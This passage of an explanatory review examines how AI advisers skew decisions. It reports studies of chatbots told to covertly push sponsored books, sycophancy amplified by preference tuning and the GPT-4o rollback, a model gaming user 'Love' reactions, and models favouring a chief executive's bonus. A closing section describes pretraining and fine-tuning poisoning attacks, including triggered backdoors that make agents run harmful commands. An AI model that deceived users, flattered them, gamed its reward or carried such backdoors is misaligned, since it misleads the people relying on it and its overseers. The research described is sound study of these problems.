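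### Advisers that argue their case

Most of these experiments used older systems that showed clinicians scores, heatmaps or a line of text and didn't let them discuss the advice. A chatbot can describe each option in its own words, adapt its arguments to the user and answer objections.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when an AI adviser is used to sell products. In January and February 2026, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book they believed they would receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. A program marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Without any influence, people would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

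Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, while the other three had instructions to persuade people to choose them.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
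| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average across all participants. Those who noticed a bias named the books they thought were promoted, and each scored the share of those books that were sponsored. Most participants noticed no bias and scored zero. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% reported a bias, and they were usually right about which books it had favoured.

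The labels and warning made little difference to people's choices. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, and the researchers recruited the two groups about three weeks apart. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but participants still chose sponsored books twice as often as they would by chance.

Conversations with the chatbots were more likely to end in a sponsored choice when the model added caveats to its descriptions of the other books or described them briefly and flatly. Superlatives for the sponsored books showed no such link, perhaps because nearly every conversation contained them. The models chose their own tactics, so these findings are correlations. A buyer might overlook the bias because each caveat can be reasonable on its own, and the buyer would have to compare the caveats across all the books to see the pattern.

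Afterwards, participants could swap their book for one dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion created genuine conviction. But most participants preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so many can't have cared much which book they had chosen, which could also explain the result.

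When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book gave it up. The share fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could have been due to chance.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, used exam-style questions, which, unlike book choices, have right answers. They showed each of 205 participants 40 questions, with an AI's answer to each and a short explanation written by the model Llama 3.3. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong, but the errors didn't favour any party. The explanations varied in their reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and the researchers removed those that seemed least trustworthy.

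Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the basis for their rating. In about 65% of cases, that basis was the explanation. In those cases, participants trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. Explanations tended to be most convincing when they resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional language were generally less convincing.

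Prior knowledge seems to have raised people's trust in correct answers more than it lowered their trust in wrong ones. People who relied on it rated their trust in correct answers at 5.76 and in wrong answers at 4.47, and Fan and colleagues therefore present it as a partial defence. But people who relied on the explanation rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.53, which is hardly higher. People may also have been more willing to say they had relied on their own knowledge when they agreed with the AI.

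Question difficulty had a clearer effect on trust in wrong answers. Participants trusted these answers about one point less when the question was easy than when it was hard. This does little to protect a buyer who consults an adviser because the question is hard.

The experiment measured how much people said they trusted the answers. An average rating of around 4.5 is close to the middle of the scale, and someone who rates an answer near the middle might or might not act on it.

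### When an agent makes the decision

Users increasingly leave decisions to software agents, which read the advice and act on it. In the workshop paper *The Illusion of Choice*, Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared people and agents in an artificial decision task with known right answers. Both relied on a system that retrieved documents before answering. In the manipulated version, some documents were false and the system had instructions to present the evidence misleadingly, so the errors were systematic. Manipulation reduced people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points and agents' accuracy by up to 28.

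Even after disclosure, only 60% of the people in the manipulated condition recognised the manipulation, and people raised false alarms in 30% of cases. If one adviser in ten were manipulated and these rates held, 60 of every 1,000 users would recognise manipulation and 270 would wrongly suspect it, so fewer than one in five suspicions would be correct. Agents raised false alarms more often, in 48% of cases.

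The agents' one clear advantage was that they corrected their initial decision 93% of the time when new evidence arrived, compared with 40% for people. This helps if the new evidence is reliable, but an agent that changes its decisions so readily may also be easy to mislead if an attacker supplies the last thing it reads.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) compares language models with people on a task where they decide how much information to uncover before making a choice. A nudge changes how the options are presented without removing any of them, for example by making some information cheaper to reveal. The models reacted to nudges much more strongly than people did, and the gap remained when the researchers used standard techniques to make the models decide more like people. A nudge designed to help people also improved some models' choices, so honest designers as well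 as attackers can use this sensitivity.

Usman (2026), in *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults*, had agents built on four open models scroll through social media posts for ten turns and then make a forced choice. To isolate the effect of the feed, the study changed the selection and order of the posts but kept the model, topic and final question the same. One-sided feeds could move agents away from the choice they would otherwise have made. Agents did not all respond the same way, so a test on one may be a poor guide to how another will behave.

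### Do laboratory tasks exaggerate reliance?

Participants in a one-hour experiment may follow advice that they would question at work. A purchasing manager, for example, knows things about her suppliers that the adviser doesn't, and she may find out later that a contract was a bad deal. Participants in the experiment have less information and little time to learn.

The point about other information applies somewhat to the book experiment, because Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. It applies less to the medical studies. Jabbour's clinicians had the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and X-rays, and Dratsch's radiologists had the mammogram. They still followed bad advice, although in a hospital they could also have consulted colleagues and ordered further tests.

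How people learn from outcomes is harder to assess in a single session. Fan and colleagues found that trust gradually fell when participants repeatedly noticed wrong answers and recovered after a run of good ones, so people adjust, but only to errors they notice. Errors are usually rarer in ordinary work than in these experiments, where between 30% and 75% of the relevant advice was wrong or biased. Rarer errors do less total harm, but they also give users longer runs of correct advice in which to build trust.

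Randomized trials in routine care are the best way to test whether AI advice helps overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several, including MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. The trial also counted *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds and include those that the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the higher detection rate did not come with more missed cancers.

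These results are good evidence that automation bias doesn't cancel out the benefits of an accurate tool, but much weaker evidence about a biased one. MASAI didn't give anyone deliberately biased advice, and it recorded fewer than 100 interval cancers in each group. A bias that led radiologists to miss more cancers of one uncommon type could go unnoticed in those totals.

Sánchez also describes a trial in which people relied on AI too little. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. If doctors ignore most of a chatbot's good advice, they may ignore much of its bias too. But training doctors to be sceptical may not be enough, because in another trial incorrect advice still misled doctors who had taken an AI literacy course.

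Experience at work doesn't always make people more independent. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm too limited to establish how large or lasting such effects are, which is fair because the studies are small and varied.

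A direct test of the objection would give biased advice to a random half of experienced users over many sessions, while all of them kept their normal sources of information and waited the usual time to learn the results. Researchers couldn't do this with live patients, but they could mix archived scans or past contracts into ordinary work. Two of the studies already have parts of this design. In the eye-tracking study, the same readers judged the same cases with and without advice, and the book experiment included a choice with a real reward.

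The bias in such a test would also have to be small. Participants in these experiments faced large biases, such as a model that predicted pneumonia for everyone over 80, and many still failed to notice. When the bias is as small as the purchasing adviser's, learning from outcomes would protect the manager only if someone compared the appraisals of many contracts with their true values.

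## How ordinary training and feedback create one-sided errors

A purchasing adviser can learn to overvalue contracts by 1% without anyone intending it. Its training examples may be unbalanced, the people who rate its answers may share a preference, or its own advice may influence the feedback its users send.

### Unbalanced training data

Suppose 53% of the appraisals in a company's old files are too high. Whether an adviser trained on those files leans high by about the same amount may depend on how noisy the data are, as it did in an experiment by Glickman and Sharot.

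Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on the 5,000 judgments, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups. For comparison, they also trained it on artificial labels.

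| Labels used for training | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with 3% switched to "sad" | 3 points | 3 points | 94% |
| Human judgments | 3 points | 15 points | 66% |
| Random, with slightly more "sad" | 3 points | 50 points | 50% |

A network trained to predict labels does best by choosing the more common label whenever the picture contains little evidence. If the labels are random but 53% of them are "sad", answering "sad" every time is right 53% of the time, and no other rule does better. When the picture is enough to determine the label, the network doesn't need to rely on which label is more common. Unbalanced files would therefore do the most damage on contracts whose documents contain little information about their value.

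The network trained on human judgments was slightly more accurate than the people it learned from (66% against 63%), and five times as biased.

Language models learn from text that mentions some companies far more often than others, which may explain why they favour certain investments. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 16,200 requests for investment advice, giving each request to every model five times. The requests varied in details such as the budget and the client's tolerance for risk. The models consistently favoured certain products, notably Apple and Microsoft shares, and prompts designed to remove this preference did not eliminate it.

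Zhi and colleagues measured the preference with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model recommends every product equally and approaches 1 if a few products get nearly all the recommendations. The average was above 0.9. Such concentration isn't necessarily an error, since someone who buys the whole American stock market in proportion to company size also puts a good deal of money into Apple and Microsoft. Finding a directional bias would require comparing the advice with what suited each client. The study also didn't trace the preference to the training data. It does show that the models would send many people, asking separately, towards the same few companies.

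More recent models may have a related fault. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to build a portfolio from 20 products for each of 1,000 invented clients. In most of the models, the client's description of their risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the weight in predicting the advice, and income hardly mattered. The full-sized GPT-5.4 used more of the information about each client.

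Ignoring a fact about a client can produce a directional bias, even though it isn't one in itself. For example, if an adviser gives too little weight to when people need their money, it will recommend too many shares to every risk-tolerant client who plans to buy a house next year.

### How a shared taste becomes a habit

Preference tuning can turn a slight taste among raters into a strong habit in the model. The reward model gives each answer a score r. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b:

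P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being picked. Suppose raters instead pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equally good answers 55% of the time. The formula then gives a reward gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20 in favour of agreeable answers.

The developer then tunes the model to produce answers with high scores. To keep it from drifting too far, the developer subtracts a penalty, β times a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of tuning without a separate reward model, starts from the known solution to this problem:

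tuned probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". After multiplying, one rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In machine learning, a model's probabilities for its possible answers are called its *policy*, so this formula gives the tuned policy.

Suppose the original model gives agreeable and frank answers equally often, and β is 0.1. Tuning multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4. The share of agreeable answers rises from 50% to about 88%, although the raters preferred them only 55% of the time.

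| β | Agreeable answers after tuning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split. A smaller β is a weaker penalty, so the model moves further towards whatever scores best. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty at all, the best-scoring answer gets all the probability, however small its lead. Even if raters chose the agreeable answer only 52% of the time, β = 0.1 would turn an even split into 69 to 31 in its favour.

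The same tuning also shifts a model much less if it already gave the frank answer almost every time. At β = 0.1, tuning would raise the share of agreeable answers from 20% to 65%, but from 1% to only about 7%.

The arithmetic assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the reward model learned their preferences exactly, and that tuning reached the best possible balance of score and penalty. Real training only approximates these conditions. The example also has two kinds of answer, equally good apart from their tone. If the frank answer were more accurate and raters noticed, its score could rise by more than 0.20, in which case tuning would make the model franker. The value of β is illustrative because its effect depends on the scale of the scores.

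### Gaps in real reward models

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that light tuning increases sycophancy on a given question if the reward model, on average, scores answers that agree with the user higher than answers that correct the user. They then check how often this happens.

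In one experiment, researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

As a simple substitute for tuning, the researchers sampled several answers from a model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Taking more samples led to more agreement with the user's mistake on questions where agreement scored higher, and to more corrections on the others. The reward models favoured correction on most questions, but a fully tuned model still agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than it had before tuning.

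The direction of a sycophantic adviser's errors depends on what its users already believe. It will agree with a manager who overvalues a contract and with a colleague who undervalues it. Across the company, these errors may cancel. But if managers usually see the supplier's asking price before they consult the adviser, and base their own estimates on it, an adviser that agrees with them will favour suppliers.

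Shapira and colleagues also show that the smallest change to the scores that stops tuning from making this worse is a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. In the 55% example, the penalty would be 0.20, which exactly closes the gap. To apply it, a developer would need a reliable way to recognize such answers, which is difficult when the user only hints at a belief.

Reward models overvalue other things besides agreement. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Good answers may happen to be longer or more technical, so comparing popular and unpopular answers wouldn't show which feature mattered. The researchers instead used *counterfactual pairs*. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration,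 so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature.

For each feature, the researchers made pairs of answers to 100 questions, with the feature exaggerated in one answer, and three people judged each pair. They also tested preference models, meaning both reward models and chatbots used as judges. The models preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half of the time. They disagreed much less about lists, because people liked those too.

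A sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data suggests why the models favor jargon. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, almost the same as the 55% in the example. Yet in the counterfactual pairs, people tended slightly to dislike the exaggerated features. Raters may have chosen the jargon-filled answers in the training data for some other merit, and the reward models may have learned to reward the jargon even though raters didn't prefer it.

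Further training on examples in which the exaggerated answer loses reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. That leaves most of it in place.

### When users' reactions become the reward

Hired raters judge answers by written guidelines, but many developers also learn from the reactions of ordinary users, which depend partly on what the model has already told them.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would give a reply a Love reaction (a heart). Users did this for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers then tuned three versions of a model for helpfulness and safety, giving predicted Love reactions weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

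In a live test, the second version received 9.7% more Love reactions than the first, and the third received 28% more. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell, although the paper's summary of its findings reports that both qualities held up. Helpfulness fell further as the weight on Love reactions increased. The reward model also gave lower scores to proper refusals, because users rarely react with Love when a chatbot refuses their request.

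When training put too much weight on Love reactions, the model began ending its replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts when ending a conversation warmly, so the model could get hearts by saying goodbye instead of by giving better replies. If a developer trained the next model on those hearts, the training data would partly reflect the first model's goodbyes.

Flattery can affect the feedback in the same way. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic answers increased people's trust in an AI, preference for it and dependence on it. Such users would probably rate a flattering model highly whether or not it had helped them.

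### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. In the first of two published accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

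The tuning formula shows how that could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores frank answers 0.10 higher than agreeable ones, while user ratings score agreeable answers 0.20 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, frank answers lead by 0.04 overall, and tuning at β = 0.1 turns an even split between the two kinds of answer into 40% agreeable. If only the weights change, so that each signal has half, agreeable answers lead by 0.05 and their share after tuning is 62%.

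OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because such trials are partly measured by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

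The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good.

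Both accounts come from the company concerned, and neither gives figures. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, so the thumbs-up reward's exact share of the blame is unknown.

### Favouring the supervisor

An adviser can lean towards someone who has given it no feedback. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models from different companies how much a fictional firm should spend on an investment. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the firm's operating income reached $9.8 million, and cutting the spending could help it reach that target. Every model had instructions to be objective and consider long-term value.

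The researchers varied three things over 5,757 trials. The model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The income forecast either cleared the target by $40,000 or missed it by $30,000. The decision concerned a research programme, a marketing campaign or an equipment purchase.

A sensible adviser might recommend deeper cuts when income falls short, whoever it reports to. To account for this, So and Imas used a *difference-in-differences* design. For each reporting line, they calculated how much the recommended cut, as a share of the budget, grew when the forecast missed the target, and then compared the increases.

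| Model reported to | Increase in the cut when the forecast missed |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8.1 points |
| Board | 3.5 points |
| Auditor | 4.3 points |

The increase was 8.1 points under the chief executive and 4.3 points under the auditor. The difference of 3.8 points, about $2,850 on the $75,000 research budget, could be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.065). The evidence was stronger when the chief executive was compared with the board and auditor together, with a difference of 4.2 points (p = 0.027).

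The equipment purchase served as a placebo test. Under accounting rules it didn't affect the operating income that decided the bonus, so a model couldn't help the chief executive by cutting it. Missing the target made no detectable difference to the decision about the purchase, whoever the model reported to.

In a follow-up on four models, the model always reported to the chief executive, but the person who would get the bonus varied. Missing the target increased the cut by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive. This is better evidence of favouritism than the main comparison because the gap is larger and the reporting line stayed the same.

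The average hides large differences between models. Five of the eight recommended significantly deeper cuts when the chief executive's bonus was at stake, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. After trial runs, So and Imas had chosen some models they expected to respond to the bonus and others they didn't. The result therefore isn't an estimate for AI advisers in general. Several of the models were also no longer current.

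Another follow-up told the models how much future value a cut would destroy. The gap between chief executive and auditor grew to 7.8 points, but mostly because models reporting to the auditor now cut less when the forecast missed. That figure also leaves out DeepSeek R1, whose result went strongly the other way. Including it reduces the gap to 4.2 points.

When So and Imas told four models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation, the effect of missing the target under the chief executive fell from 9.7 points to 1.9. General reminders to disclose conflicts or to consider everyone affected did less. A company could easily add the more specific instruction if it knew which incentive to name.

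The study doesn't show which part of training produced the favouritism. Preference tuning towards agreeable answers is a plausible source, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

### From advice to new training data

An adviser's recommendations shape decisions, and records of those decisions may become training data for its successor. Suppose the purchasing manager from the earlier example gives the appraisal a weight of w when she settles on a price, and her own estimates are unbiased. A year later, the company trains a new adviser on the prices paid, as if they were the true values. If the same flaw in training adds another 1% each time, then

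next adviser's bias = 1% + w × current adviser's bias

With w at one half, the bias rises from 1% to 1.5%, then 1.75%, and levels off at 2%. In general, the bias approaches 1% / (1 − w), so a manager who gives the appraisal 90% of the weight lets it grow to 10%. With w at 1, her independent judgment no longer limits the bias, which rises by another percentage point every year.

That judgment may not stay independent. In the faces experiment, Glickman and Sharot had new participants judge each group of faces, see the biased network's answer, and then decide whether to change their own. Participants chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they had seen any of the network's answers. By the last round, they chose it 61.4% of the time in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that group. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change.

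A second experiment compared biased advice with noisy advice. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. One program overstated the figure by about 25 points on average, while another made random errors of the same average size. After working with the biased program, people's own estimates were too high by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 at the start. The noisy program caused no significant bias.

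Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the new participants' answers, so their experiment shows the steps of the loop but not how far the bias would grow. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that such biases compound, with each generation of models more distorted than the last. It cites hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. It also cites evidence that language models prefer text written by language models. This preference could favour suppliers who use one to write their offers, which would fill the company's records with similar text.

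These findings make the loop plausible, but they don't show that bias must keep growing. In the purchasing example, the bias levels off as long as some independent judgment enters the data, and a developer who notices the problem can correct it between generations.

Missing outcomes can create a directional bias even when the adviser starts without one. Suppose 100 new suppliers each offer a $100,000 contract that is really worth $102,000. The adviser values half of them $5,000 too high and half $5,000 too low, so its average error is zero. The company accepts the 50 offers valued at $107,000 and rejects the 50 valued at $97,000.

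Over the next year the company learns what the accepted contracts were worth, and the adviser's estimates for those suppliers fall to the correct $102,000. The company learns nothing about the suppliers it rejected, so their estimates remain $5,000 too low. The average error across all 100 suppliers is now −$2,500, and all the remaining errors are underestimates of rejected suppliers. More records of accepted contracts won't help, because the company never buys from those suppliers. To correct the errors, it would have to accept a random selection of the offers that the adviser recommends rejecting, and pay for the ones that are bad.

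## How an attacker can plant a bias during training

The biases described so far arose in training unintentionally. To plant one, an attacker has to get material into a developer's training process, and the access required depends on the stage. Almost anyone can publish text that may end up in pretraining data. Fine-tuning examples come from a smaller group of contractors and data vendors. Ordinary users supply some of the feedback for preference tuning, and a distilled model learns from whatever its teacher model outputs.

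### Text on the public web

Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by the share of the data the attacker controlled, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning a fixed share takes more documents, which made large models look hard to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

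They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

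Each of these documents contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally the rest of the time, but they did not learn to give biased advice. A purchasing adviser with this fault would produce gibberish whenever a contract contained the phrase, which would sabotage its work without favouring any supplier. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents.

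They also didn't put these models through the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The trigger slowly became less reliable as they continued pretraining the model on clean text. The 250-document result is therefore good evidence of how little it takes to plant a simple behaviour in a base model, but weak evidence of how much of that behaviour would remain by the time customers use the model.

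### A preference between two names

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could plant a preference for one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus, which is much closer to biased advice. Their attacker has no access to the developer and only posts comments on other people's websites, hoping some will end up in training data.

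To estimate how often that would happen, the researchers examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived conversion to plain text. Of those, 5.5% were on pages that then passed one openly documented training pipeline's filters for spam, foreign-language text and poor writing.

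0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

About one attempt in 750 would therefore succeed. The filters weren't designed to recognize propaganda, and pages with their original comments didn't pass much more often (7.2%). Other developers may filter differently, and some websites may block automated posting in ways the researchers couldn't see, since they posted nothing on real sites. Online advertisements wouldn't work for the attacker, because their text doesn't appear in the plain text that developers extract from a page.

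The researchers then trained models on text containing short questions and answers that favoured one competitor. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped, a form of *swap test*. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on unpoisoned examples of requests and good replies, which is called *instruction tuning*, and measured again. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the results were as follows.

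| Parameters | Shift in the base model | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 150 million | +20.1 points | +5.6 points |
| 260 million | +19.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 709 million | +20.7 points | +0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

The largest base model preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. After instruction tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The test used only 20 items for each of three pairs of names, so the remaining difference may be noise. If it were real and carried over to decisions, it would shift about 260 of 10,000 evenly matched contracts, roughly half as many as the 1% tilt in the two-bidder example.

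The attack also got weaker when the researchers made the poisoned text harder to spot by removing labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which are easy to filter out. Without any labels, the text still shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points, but the shift disappeared after instruction tuning.

Graf and colleagues varied the share of training text that was poisoned, but their figures are consistent with the amount of poisoned text mattering more than its share. At about 40 training tokens per parameter, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on roughly 260,000 poisoned tokens when 0.01% of its data was poisoned, and it shifted by 9.5 points. At the same ratio, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on roughly 284,000 poisoned tokens when 0.001% of its data was poisoned. It shifted by 11.1 points, even though it was trained on eleven times as much clean text.

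The attack would still take a lot of work. Combining their estimate with the 250 documents of the gibberish experiment, the researchers conclude that an attacker would have to post on between 100,000 and a million pages. But those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, far more than a comment. At the lowest poisoning rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, equivalent to over 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. If each page carried one such comment and one attempt in 750 succeeded, the attacker would have to post on nearly 8 million pages, and would gain 2.3 points after instruction tuning.

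Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the claims that favoured one side. A faithful paraphrase of "Boeing is better" still favours Boeing. The researchers suggest that developers filter comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page over time, though they haven't tested these defences.

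False claims can do harm without favouring a company. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the benchmarks commonly used for medical AI. The researchers also tested a defence that checks each answer against a structured database of medical knowledge, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. A similar check could help with factual claims about a supplier, but no database records whether the supplier's offer is the better one.

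### A trigger that survives later training

Instruction tuning removed most of the preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but a behaviour tied to a trigger can last longer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of which were poisoned. The poisoned data was meant to make the eventual agent run a harmful command whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers then trained the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. All this later training, including fine-tuning and preference tuning, used clean data.

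One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in the address of a file, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The table shows the share of prompts on which the agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. These results are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

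| Parameters | Company name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Without a trigger, poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

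Scoring each prompt by the best of 32 attempts suits an attacker who wants to break into a computer, because one success is enough. It is less informative about an adviser, whose bias depends on the average over all its answers. An agent that produced the command in only 8% of attempts on every prompt would still score about 93%.

The amount of poison was also large. A rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The 4-billion-parameter model still produced the command on some prompts when the poisoning rate was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the gibberish experiment. However, an attack that works only occasionally might compromise a machine but hardly change which supplier wins most contracts.

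Larger models retained more of the triggered command in one study but less of the preference in the other. One possible reason is that clean training rarely includes the trigger, so the model never learns a different response to it, whereas learning to give balanced answers might weaken a preference that affects every comparison. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also used different poisoned text, later training and measurement methods.

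### Examples written by a contractor

Poisoning fine-tuning data requires more access than poisoning pretraining data, but the data sets are much smaller. Developers often buy examples from vendors that hire many remote workers, so a dishonest worker could contribute a few poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues tested this stage too. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and repeated some of the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The models' general abilities barely changed.

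*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* describes an attack in which the attacker writes training examples that do the requested task properly and also promote a product. The attack needs no trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the task was to summarize product reviews, and the poisoned summaries recommended a fictional shop called Gibble. The researchers added 25 of these summaries to a training set of about 10,000 examples for a teacher model with 9 billion parameters. They then trained a student model with 2 billion parameters on the teacher's answers.

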